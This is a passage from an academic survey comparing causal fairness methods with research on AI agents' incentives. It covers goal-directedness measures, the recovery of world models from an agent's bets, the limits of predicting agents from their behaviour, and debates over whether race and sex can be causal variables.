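| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of comparing only two explanations. Assigning each move a probability of one quarter would predict the random path better than either explanation does, so the 12 to 1 odds mean only that the device explanation predicts the path less badly than the other one.

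The verdict also depends on which explanations the observer includes. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another, the device explanation was heavily favoured. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agent explanation was heavily favoured instead. The list of goals also left out avoiding walls, which might have explained the second row quite well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the verdict is relative to the observer.

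The problem remains even if the observer considers every possible explanation. Suppose the observer writes each explanation as a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. One of the device programs will contain a general planner and a goal. This program is longer than a description of the goal alone only by the length of the planner, so no amount of behaviour can favour the agent explanation by more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising slow programs, since planning takes time. But if agent explanations are not penalised for their planning time, almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty on goals. The observer has to choose the size of these penalties.

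This approach and Kenton and colleagues' definition can classify the same system differently. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the game of Go, can play well without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues consider it a good candidate for an agent explanation because "it wants to win" is shorter than the list of numerical weights needed to describe its reactions. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the trained network would probably not be an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if the rules changed.

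### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The score is based on a family of predictions

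π(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_{d′} exp(β E[U | d′, s])

where d is the move, s is the side the cheese is on, and β says how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 the predicted moves are random, and as β grows they approach the best possible ones. Among all policies that earn a given average utility, the one in this family is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does.

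1. Find the β that predicts the mouse best. Here it is ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8 for moving towards the cheese.
2. Calculate the average log probability of the mouse's actual moves: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Subtract the result for random guessing, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is 0.19.

A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided it would get the same score, because β can be negative. Doubling the utility does not change the score, and the score is zero if the decision cannot affect the utility.

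If the goal is unknown, the analyst chooses some variables and takes the highest score over all the utility functions that depend on them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a recommender suspected of influencing users' preferences in an unknown direction. But a high score would not show that the system influences them for its own sake. In the earlier invented example, political posts change the user's opinion and also get the most clicks, so a system that always chose them would score 0.69 for both clicks and opinion.

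A high score for an intermediate variable sometimes follows from the graph. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a set of variables blocks every path between a system's decisions and its target, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. A system that pursues an outcome next week through its effects on tomorrow will therefore also appear to have goals for tomorrow. An instrumental control incentive alone does not guarantee a high score, because the system may do best when the intermediate variable takes different values in different circumstances, and then no single goal for that variable predicts its behaviour well.

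MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score stayed high when they let the algorithm search for the goal, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the true one.

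Calculating the measure requires running other policies in the same environment, so recorded behaviour alone is not enough. The measure also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. A system can also score low because its goal involves a variable that nobody measured, so a low score is not good evidence that a system has no goals.

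### Recovering a causal graph from bets

An agent's decisions can also reveal what it has learned about causes. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly predicting whether X is 0 or 1. The agent knows that X is 1 with probability θ, but we do not know θ. We tell the agent that we will leave X alone with probability q and otherwise set it to 0. The probability that X is 1 is then qθ, so the agent should predict 1 only if qθ is above 0.5. We raise q gradually and find that the agent switches from predicting 0 to predicting 1 at q = 0.625, so θ = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

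The same method can reveal an arrow in the causal graph, and even the distribution of a variable the agent never bets on. In this invented example, the agent bets on Y, and we want to know whether X affects Y. We leave Y alone with probability q and otherwise set it to the value in the second column.

| What we do to X | Value we otherwise give Y | q at which the bet switches | Implied chance that Y = 1 |
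|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Set it to 0 | 1 | 0.714 | 0.3 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0.833 | 0.6 |

The first two rows show that X affects Y. If X and Y have no hidden common cause, the third row also gives the probability x that X is 1. Since 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.6, x = 0.6. We could not have inferred the arrow's direction from observations of X and Y alone.

*Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, proves a general version of this result. Suppose we know an agent's best decision rule under every mixture of local interventions, which change a variable's value regardless of other variables, for example by fixing, shifting or reversing it. For almost all decision problems of a certain type, we can then work out the causal graph over every variable that influences utility, along with all the probabilities. If the agent falls slightly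 short of the best result, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, and we may miss weak arrows. Conversely, an agent that has the causal model can work out the best decision under any such intervention.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment does but cannot relearn the job by experimenting on patients. To keep making good decisions in this and every similar ward, the doctor must know how diseases, symptoms and side effects influence one another.

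The proof makes several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not influence any of the variables that determine its utility.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent performs well under every local intervention and every mixture of them, given a description of the change.
- The model includes all common causes, and the analyst knows the utility function.
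- No effect disappears through a numerical coincidence. For example, if X changes only the spread of Y and the best decision depends only on Y's average, the decisions do not reveal the effect of X.

The first assumption rules out any variable that an agent could have an instrumental incentive to control. In the recommender, opinion lies between the decision and clicks (D→O→C), so the theorem does not apply. It can apply to the model that predicts applicants' grades, since a prediction does not change the grade. The theorem can therefore recover the kind of graph behind a response incentive, but not the kind behind an instrumental control incentive. Richens and Everitt expect the proof to work without this assumption, which mainly simplifies the argument, but they do not show that it does.

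Richens and Everitt also see an application to fairness research. Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model, and Fawkes and colleagues, among others, doubt that analysts can obtain one. Richens and Everitt reply that sufficiently capable agents must already have learned such a model and that analysts can extract it.

This does not solve the problem of an unknown graph. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. If a university's records fit several graphs, training on those records cannot reliably produce an agent that copes with every intervention. We could still infer something about a less capable agent's beliefs from its bets, but those beliefs might be wrong, and we could check them only by carrying out the interventions ourselves, which we usually can't do for race. The theorem also lets us recover only the effects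 of interventions, and the earlier coin example showed that these are not enough to determine whether counterfactual fairness holds.

### Agents that change their environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions affect what happens next. The agent sees the complete state of its environment and receives goals that may take many steps to achieve. A world model here means the transition probabilities, P(next state | current state, action).

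To find one of these probabilities, we can give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door 100 times. Its first action commits it to predicting either that at most k pushes will open the door or that more than k will, and it succeeds if its prediction is true. If it chooses "more than k" up to k = 69 and "at most k" from k = 70, its behaviour implies that a push opens the door about 70% of the time.

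Let n be the largest number of steps in a goal, and suppose the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201. Even with δ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.05 for goals of 2,001 steps. An agent that completes very long tasks even occasionally must therefore have an accurate model. The requirement is weaker for rare events, where a small absolute error can be large relative to the true probability. It does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to infer anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are optimal.

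The world model may still lack the arrow that an incentive analysis needs. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that transition probabilities do not generally identify causal relations between variables in the same state. Suppose the recommender's next state includes both opinion and clicks, and two models agree that political posts change opinion (O = D). In the first model, clicks are C = 3 + D + 2O, and in the second they are C = 3 + 3D. In both, political posts (D = 1) lead to the new opinion and 6 clicks, and neutral posts (D = 0) lead to the old opinion and 3 clicks. The transition probabilities are identical, but only the first model gives the system an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

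Nayebi also shows that even exact transition probabilities do not generally determine counterfactuals, for the same reason as in the coin example. These limits apply even to a perfect agent, so making the agent more capable does not remove them.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does not choose randomly and that it does well on every goal in the test. Nayebi's main results allow random choices and require only good performance on average. A bet on an event with a probability of 0.8 shows why this can be enough. An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w wins 0.8 − 0.6w of the time, which is a proportional loss of 0.75w compared with always betting correctly. If the loss is at most 3%, the agent makes the wrong bet at most 4% of the time. Bets on events with a probability close to 0.5 reveal much less, because choosing the wrong side barely lowers the agent's chance of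 winning.

The approach also covers agents that see only part of the state. A yes-or-no bet cannot recover a probability here, because an agent would bet on an event whether its probability was 0.6 or 0.8. Nayebi instead offers a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this with different chances. Changing q in the earlier example served the same purpose. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. This recovers the agent's predictions of future observations, but not necessarily the hidden causes, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations.

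### Predicting an agent in a new environment

All these methods require an agent that responds to many specially designed questions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, instead ask what an observer can predict after watching an agent in a single environment. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its internal causal model implies is best, and that it is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in that environment.

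In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The variable Z describes a patient's blood pressure and equals 1 for 40% of patients. The observer knows how often each treatment works for each value of Z. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes Z at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit everything the observer has seen but give different results for these new patients.

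| Situation | Success rate of treatment 0 | Success rate of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Drug fixes Z at 1, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Drug fixes Z at 1, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose treatment 1 if it had learned the first model and treatment 0 if it had learned the second. Its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has learned.

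Bellot and colleagues calculate how much the models can differ, using the same kind of reasoning as partial identification in fairness research. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose Z was already 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so these patients contribute 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage across the whole population. The remaining 60% could all respond only to treatment 0 or all respond only to treatment 1. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1's advantage is anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

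When Z does not depend on the treatment and the AI has no other information about a patient, the observer can rule out decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) − P_{d*}(Z = z, Y = 1) − P(Z ≠ z) > 0

where Y = 1 means success and z is the value that the intervention imposes. If this holds for no pair of decisions, the observer cannot rule out any of them. Suppose instead that Z had already been 1 for 80% of patients, with the same success rates among them. The left side would be 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. This would be a useful safety guarantee if treatment 0 were dangerous.

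The guarantee is harder to obtain under weaker assumptions. The table gives lower bounds on how much better the AI might consider each treatment than the other. A positive number in either column would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means the observer has learned nothing.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug fixes Z at 1 and the AI is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 |
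| As above, but its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Grounded, but its own measure of success agrees with at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| New population in which Z is 1 for 90% of patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Z changes in a completely unknown way | −1 | −1 |

An observer can narrow down an agent's possible goals and causal beliefs by watching the agent in several environments or by justifying assumptions about its causal graph, such as the absence of certain hidden causes.

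### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues apply the same method to an agent's beliefs about fairness. Let Z now be a protected attribute with values z₀ and z₁, and let Y be the agent's utility, between 0 and 1. For people with Z = z₀, the counterfactual fairness gap of a decision d is

E[Y_{d, z₁} | z₀] − E[Y_d | z₀]

which is how much the agent believes its utility would change if these people had the other value of the attribute and received the same decision. Behaviour reveals the second term but says nothing about the first. If the second term is 0.7, the gap could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero and always has a width of 1, like the ranges Wu and colleagues found when a hidden cause was possible. Bellot and colleagues conclude that an observer can never establish from behaviour alone that an AI "intends" to be unfair, or that it is close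 to being fair.

This gap differs from counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it, which depends on whether the decision would change if the protected attribute were different. If a university predicts the same grade for every applicant, its predictions are counterfactually fair. But the gap is not zero if the system is rewarded for accuracy and race affects grades in its model. The gap describes the agent's beliefs about the effects of race, so calling a gap of zero an intention to be fair seems too strong. The theorem therefore does not prevent an auditor from testing whether decisions depend on race.

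The range is also this wide because the agent's model may include a hidden common cause of the attribute and the outcome. If an observer could rule out such a cause, and considered no other information about each person, the missing term would equal the average utility for people with Z = z₁, which the observer can see. But an observer cannot tell from behaviour in one environment whether the agent's model contains such a cause.

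Behaviour reveals somewhat more about harm. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harming someone who would have done better under a default alternative. Their printed bounds for this quantity appear to contain an error. If both treatments always worked, the formula would give a harm of 1, although neither treatment could harm anyone. The bounds that follow from their definition are

max{0, E[Y_{d₀}] − E[Y_d]} ≤ harm ≤ min{E[Y_{d₀}], 1 − E[Y_d]}

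where d is the chosen decision and d₀ is the default. Among the original patients, choosing treatment 0 when treatment 1 is the default lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%. A grounded AI must therefore believe that this choice harms at least 20% of patients and at most 60%.

Bellot and colleagues argue that these limits are a reason to design or infer an AI system's world model instead of relying on its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a neural network's internal workings could identify its goals more reliably than watching what it does. In 2024, however, they considered such methods too immature to replace behavioural ones.

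## Disagreements about variables that data cannot settle

Most of the methods described so far address how the variables in a given list affect one another. Some disagreements are about the list itself. More data would not settle whether sex is a separate variable from the way society treats women, or whether a variable counts as an agent's goal.

### Whether sex can be a cause on its own

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programs and 35% of the women. Admission rates within departments were roughly equal. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Pearl's causal graph of this case has arrows from sex to department choice, from department choice to admission, and from sex directly to admission. He equates intentional discrimination with the direct effect, which is how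 admission would change if an applicant's sex were different but their department were the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this calculation misunderstands what sex is. The calculation relies on modularity, the assumption that one mechanism in a causal model can change while the others stay the same. Under this assumption, if men and women began applying to mathematics at equal rates, admissions committees would still treat male and female applicants exactly as they do now. They reply that sex, as a social category, partly consists of patterns such as men choosing mathematics more often. They call these patterns constitutive features of the category, not effects of it. In their view, removing the patterns would change what the category means, and therefore how people respond to it.

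In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's analogy, attending Sunday Mass is part of what it is to be Catholic, rather than an effect of being Catholic. A causal model with an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" implies that Catholicism would otherwise stay the same if all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead. They accept that an individual can be Catholic and skip Mass, but their claim is about the category, because researchers use these models to describe general relationships rather than particular people.

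They also argue that these patterns explain why discrimination is wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unkind and irrational, but it isn't wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. On this view, a causal graph that treats career aims and department choice as separate from sex strips sex of the features that make acting on it discriminatory.

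The earlobe argument is better at explaining why discrimination is wrong than at showing that sex has no direct effect. A researcher can send out identical applications marked male or female and count the acceptances. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such experiments are possible but deny that the experiments isolate sex from its associations. A committee that reads "female" on a mathematics application may also think of how few women study mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose constitutive diagrams as an alternative, which would show the practices and beliefs that make up a category. They do not draw one for sex, and they leave open how to decide which features are constitutive.

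Part of their objection is causal, and a mechanised causal graph could represent that part. If equal application rates would stop committees from associating mathematics with men, then an arrow runs from the mechanism for department choice to the mechanism for admission. Evidence could help show whether that arrow exists. But no experiment could test the further claim that sex would then be a different variable, because that claim is about meaning.

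### Perceived race and other replies

Pearl and others hold that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. Clark and Madelyn Glymour take this view in their 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that the difficulty is conceptual rather than practical. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which is not water, so we would learn nothing from it about how water behaves.

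Kusner and colleagues defend race as a cause on the grounds that researchers can experiment on aspects of it, such as how others perceive a person's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reject this reply because people do not agree on what race is, and so do not agree on what they are perceiving. They consider three views:

- Biological essentialists divide people by inherited physical features.
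- Sceptics say that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change in a counterfactual.
- Constructivists say that history and political power created races. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that this view preserves race as a category for fighting injustice, and that we arguably cannot vary it separately from that purpose.

They conclude that counterfactual fairness may fit only the biological view, which they consider scientifically outdated.

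This conclusion seems too strong. An experiment that randomises the names on job applications requires agreement about which names to use, but not about what race is. Even someone who thinks races do not exist can accept that employers believe in them and act on that belief.

However, perceived race is only enough to test a single decision for bias, not to calculate how an applicant's whole record would have differed. In the law school model, race influences undergraduate grades, which applicants earn before any admissions officer sees their application, so the officer's perception cannot have caused those grades. To include the effect on grades, an analyst would have to imagine that teachers, neighbours and employers had perceived the applicant differently since childhood, and perhaps that people had perceived the applicant's parents differently too.

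Loftus and colleagues suggest reading the counterfactual as a comparison between two hypothetical people with the same background variables but different races. This avoids claiming that a particular person could have been of another race, but an analyst still has to decide which traits belong to the background. If a student's motivation depends partly on how teachers treated students of that race, then motivation is not a background variable, and the earlier ranking by motivation is no longer fair.

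### Which paths are acceptable

People who agree about every variable and arrow may still disagree about which effects are unfair. In the Berkeley case, Loftus and colleagues say that an analyst could assume applicants chose their departments freely and so call the path through department choice fair, but that this is "a judgement call". The researchers who published the Berkeley data in 1975 concluded that socialisation and education had pushed women towards more crowded and less well-funded fields. On that view, the outcome could be unfair even if the admissions decisions were unbiased.

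A similar dispute arises when a third variable influences both the protected attribute and the decision. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) count the resulting association as a form of discrimination they call spurious. Loftus and colleagues consider it unfair only if the third variable is also a protected attribute.

In the university example, an analyst who treats a moral dispute as uncertainty about the causal model could end up rejecting a moral view on factual grounds. Someone who believes that race has no effect on study hours would propose the same candidate model as Russell and colleagues' strict meritocrat. Evidence that race reduces study time by five hours through paid work would refute the first person's belief but not the view of the meritocrat, who accepts the effect and considers it fair. An analyst who dropped the model because it did not fit the data would be rejecting the meritocrat's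 view as well.

Nor does requiring fairness in both models produce a compromise. Suppose the university scores students by w_S × study hours + w_J × hours of paid work. In the original model, changing A from 1 to 0 raises study by 5 hours and lowers paid work by 10, so the score shifts by 5w_S − 10w_J. This is zero only if w_J is half of w_S, which amounts to ranking students by motivation. The result of adding the meritocrat's model depends on what that model says about paid work:

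- If paid work also keeps its actual value, the score never shifts in the meritocrat's model. That model adds no constraint, so the university must still rank by motivation, and the meritocrat has no influence on the outcome.
- If paid work changes but study does not, the score shifts by −10w_J in the meritocrat's model. Both weights must then be zero, so every student gets the same score.

In neither case can the university rank students by study hours alone, which is what the meritocrat wanted to allow.

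It is clearer to keep one causal model and state separately which paths are acceptable. Loftus and colleagues do this with path-specific counterfactual fairness. In a version of their example, sex A influences department choice D, and both influence funding F. An analyst accepts effects that pass through department choice, but not a direct effect of sex on funding or on the prediction. The predictor must then have the same distribution, given the applicant's actual records, in these two cases:

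Ŷ(a, F(a, D(a)), D(a)) and Ŷ(a′, F(a′, D(a)), D(a))

In the second expression, the applicant keeps the department they actually chose, but funding and the prediction respond to the other sex.

As an invented example, let funding in thousands of dollars be F = 10 − 4D − 3A, where A is 1 for women and D is 1 for humanities. A woman in humanities receives 3, and a man in the same department would receive 6. An analyst who objects only to the direct effect of gender would therefore reject a predictor that uses funding alone, but accept one that first adds 3 to women's funding. Now suppose that this woman would have chosen mathematics (D = 0) had she been a man, so that her funding would have been 10. A second analyst, who also considers the path through department choice unfair, would reject the corrected predictor because it gives her only 6. The two analysts use the same equations and differ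 only in which paths they accept, so their disagreement is moral.

This approach still treats department choice as separable from sex, so it does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann.

### How omitted variables change decisions and utilities

The labels in a causal influence diagram also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the model omits an agent's true utility but includes the direct causes of that utility, their agent discovery algorithm will label those causes as utilities. If the model omits a decision, the algorithm will label the variables that the decision directly influences as decisions.

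In one example, a thermometer's blueprint influences the thermometer, which influences whether its readings are correct.

| Variables included | Labelled as a decision | Labelled as a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

Kenton and colleagues consider all three models reasonable. A designer chooses a blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wants that thermometer to give correct readings. Leaving out the blueprint also changes what the thermometer's mechanism describes, from how a factory turns a blueprint into a thermometer to which thermometers get made.

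The consequences can be more serious for the recommender. In the earlier example, where C = 3 + D + 2O and O = D, the system chooses political posts (D = 1). If an experimenter reversed the effect of posts on opinion, so that O = 1 − D, neutral posts would get 5 clicks and political posts only 4, so the system would switch to neutral posts. When the model includes clicks, opinion fails the goal test because the experimenter can disconnect clicks from it. When the model omits clicks, the experimenter has nothing to disconnect, so opinion passes and the algorithm labels it a utility. An analyst would conclude that changing opinions is a goal of the system in itself, and might not realise that a different reward would remove the incentive.

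### The frame-dependence of agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices made by the observer. They start from four conditions for agency:

- **A boundary between the agent and its surroundings.** For a program that uses a neural network, an observer could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers.
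- **Being the source of its own actions.** Following Kenton and colleagues, they say that this depends on which causal variables the observer chooses.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could count as having the goal of setting it to 20°.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

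Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame and describe them as arbitrary. Their examples show that an observer has to make these choices, but not that every choice is equally good. Kenton and colleagues' test for adaptation, for instance, excludes the broken thermostat because its setting never changes. Abel and colleagues could correctly reply that choosing this test is itself a choice of frame, but some frames would still predict a system's behaviour better than others. Following Dennett, they suggest judging frames by their predictive or explanatory power, but they leave open the question of how to choose. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof.

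The dispute about agents is less troublesome than the one about sex. The three thermometer models do not contradict one another, and an analyst who adds the missing variable can predict how the labels will change. Adding variables does not resolve the dispute about sex, because if an analyst adds career aims and treatment by teachers to the graph, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can object that it now separates even more of what constitutes sex from the variable called "sex". Kenton and colleagues' advice that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another does not resolve it either, because a woman can apply to any department.

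### Methods that work without a single true graph

Averaging over graphs makes little sense in these disputes. FairPFN and the bootstrap method give each graph a weight, which an analyst would normally interpret as the graph's plausibility. But a 30% weight on the meritocrat's model would not be the probability that the meritocrat is right about fairness. Weighting the three thermometer models would be equally pointless, since all three are correct.

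A causal discovery algorithm such as PC would probably connect religion and church attendance if given data on them, but its output would not show whether one causes the other or is part of what the other means. Sensitivity analysis and partial identification assume that there is a true effect to estimate. This is reasonable for the name on a job application, which an experimenter can change. But if race is not separable from its supposed effects, "the effect of race on grades" may have no true value, and a range of possible values would then be meaningless.

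Multi-World Fairness still makes sense if each candidate model represents a standard that some group holds, instead of a guess about the facts. A predictor that passes would then be acceptable, within the tolerance, by every group's standard. This approach requires no probabilities, but the university example shows that the strictest standard may determine the result.

The path tests for incentives also remain valid for each diagram, provided its mechanisms meet the conditions described earlier. An analyst can run the tests with several choices of variables and investigate any incentive that appears. As in the actor-critic case, a simpler diagram can reveal an incentive that the tests miss on a more detailed one.

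Documentation such as Causal Cards does not require a single true graph either. Kasirzadeh and Smart propose questions it could include, such as what the designers take race to be, whom they consulted, and why they chose that view. They also ask whether a claim such as "Nora would have been admitted if she had not been Latina" remains true under a different method of evaluating counterfactuals. One method compares the actual world with the most similar worlds in which Nora is not Latina, and people can disagree about which worlds those are.

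## Which methods the two fields shared

Incentive researchers took their definition of a fair decision directly from fairness research. Both fields also built on the same earlier work on causality, but their reference lists show little evidence that either borrowed the other's methods for handling an uncertain causal graph.

### A borrowed definition

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) already used fairness as a test case. It introduced the observation incentive, an agent's reason to learn a variable's value before deciding, and used it to predict whether a system would infer a sensitive attribute from a fact about an applicant.

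A year later, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* adopted and credited Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness. It also proved the equivalence described earlier between response incentives and unfair optimal rules. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues repeats this result.

The proof shows that the two concepts are mathematically connected. Suppose an optimal admissions rule is counterfactually fair but sometimes chooses at random, for instance between admitting an applicant and putting them on a waiting list. Because the rule is fair, changing the applicant's race cannot change which decisions are possible. There is therefore another optimal rule that ignores race, such as always admitting this applicant, so race has no response incentive. Conversely, if race has no response incentive, some optimal rule does not respond to race, and that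 rule is counterfactually fair.

The 2020 preprint also cites Silvia Chiappa's work on path-specific counterfactual fairness, but leaves a path-specific response incentive to future work. In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt used paths differently, in a paper on training agents to pursue only effects that do not pass through certain variables.

In 2025, Bellot and colleagues also adapted Kusner and colleagues' definition to describe what an agent believes about the effects of a protected attribute. In each of these cases, incentive researchers borrowed a standard for judging decisions, but not a way to judge them when the causal graph is uncertain.

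### What the reference lists show

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, does not cite Russell and colleagues on Multi-World Fairness, Kilbertus and colleagues on unmeasured confounding, or even Kusner and colleagues. Its review of causal discovery also omits Zuo and colleagues, though their paper came out the same year. Bellot and colleagues discuss fairness and cite Kusner and colleagues and several other works there, but not the Russell, Kilbertus, or Zuo papers on uncertain graphs or hidden causes.

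Citations are also missing in the other direction. Three fairness papers from 2026 deal directly with uncertain graphs, but none cites *Discovering Agents* or the work on incentives. Valério and colleagues compare their audit with all three earlier fairness methods. Chikahara cites Russell and colleagues but not the other two. He also cites a reinforcement learning paper, but it is about a function that approximates a maximum. Zanna and colleagues cite none of the three methods, although they recommend sensitivity analysis and averaging over causal models as future work.

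A missing citation does not prove that researchers invented a method independently. They may have known about earlier work and considered it irrelevant, or learned the idea from a colleague. Omissions are also common within fairness research. Chikahara credits a 2024 paper as the first to use a partially directed graph for fairness under graph uncertainty, although Zuo and colleagues had done so in 2022. The 2022 and 2024 papers share three authors. The later papers on FairPFN and on recourse do not cite Multi-World Fairness.

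The two groups of researchers were also in contact. Chiappa and Everitt co-wrote a 2022 paper on unfairness introduced by training, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who criticised counterfactual fairness for its treatment of race, co-wrote a 2021 paper on recommenders that tamper with their users. Kenton and colleagues cite both papers in *Discovering Agents*. So at least Everitt, who was on that team, knew the literature on causal fairness well, which makes it more likely that the team saw no need for methods like Multi-World Fairness than that nobody on it had heard of them.

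### Common sources

Both fields take structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals from Judea Pearl. Both also draw on earlier work on calculating bounds when the data do not determine an answer. Bellot and colleagues trace their bounds to work by James Robins, Charles Manski and Pearl from 1989 onwards, and cite a 1997 paper by Alexander Balke and Pearl. Wu and colleagues' PC-Fairness lists every way a variable could respond to its causes, a technique that Balke and Pearl introduced in the 1990s.

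The shared origin is visible in the formulas. In the earlier lending example, the lender approved 40% of the members of group 0. If there may be a hidden cause, changing these members' group could change their approval rate by anything from −40 to +60 percentage points. The formula that Bellot and colleagues derive for an agent's beliefs about fairness gives the same range, −0.4 to 0.6, if approval counts as a utility of 1 and rejection as 0.

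Bellot and colleagues also carry out a kind of sensitivity analysis. They consider an agent that ignores differences in utility of up to λ. In the variant of their medical example where 80% of patients already have Z = 1, an observer can be sure that the agent considers treatment 1 better than treatment 0 by at least 0.2. The observer can then rule out treatment 0 only if λ is less than 0.2. Fairness researchers do the same when they report the smallest amount of confounding that would change a verdict.

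Both fields also drew on causal discovery, though they took different things from it. When Russell and colleagues told reviewers that PC or FCI could supply candidate models, they cited *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Kenton and colleagues do not cite the book, but they cite a 2005 paper by Frederick Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines on how many experiments it takes to identify a causal graph. They also cite a 2019 review of discovery methods by Glymour, Kun Zhang and Spirtes, as do all three of the 2026 fairness papers.

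Neither team relied heavily on this work. Russell and colleagues wrote their candidate models by hand. Kenton and colleagues used their own leave-one-out procedure and mentioned the 2005 paper as a possible source of faster methods for the loop-free part of the graph.

Mechanised causal graphs come partly from the work of the statistician Philip Dawid. In 2002, he drew graphs in which each variable has an extra node for the parameters of its distribution. He acknowledged that these parameter nodes could be linked but did not study the links. Kenton and colleagues made them their main subject. None of the three fairness papers from 2026 cites Dawid, so they do not appear to draw on his work.

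The two fields have used different methods that Elias Bareinboim helped to develop. Chikahara uses an algorithm that Bareinboim helped to develop for learning arrows between clusters of variables. Kenton and colleagues and *Robust agents learn causal world models* both use a way of representing changed mechanisms that Bareinboim developed with Juan Correa.

### The methods compared

| Purpose | Fairness research | Agent research | Relationship |
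|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether a decision responds to a protected attribute | Counterfactual fairness | Response incentives | Shared |
| Satisfy several candidate models at once | Multi-World Fairness | No equivalent | Absent from agent research |
| Measure sensitivity or calculate bounds | Kilbertus and colleagues' correlated noise, PC-Fairness | Limits on predicting behaviour, by Bellot and colleagues | Common source |
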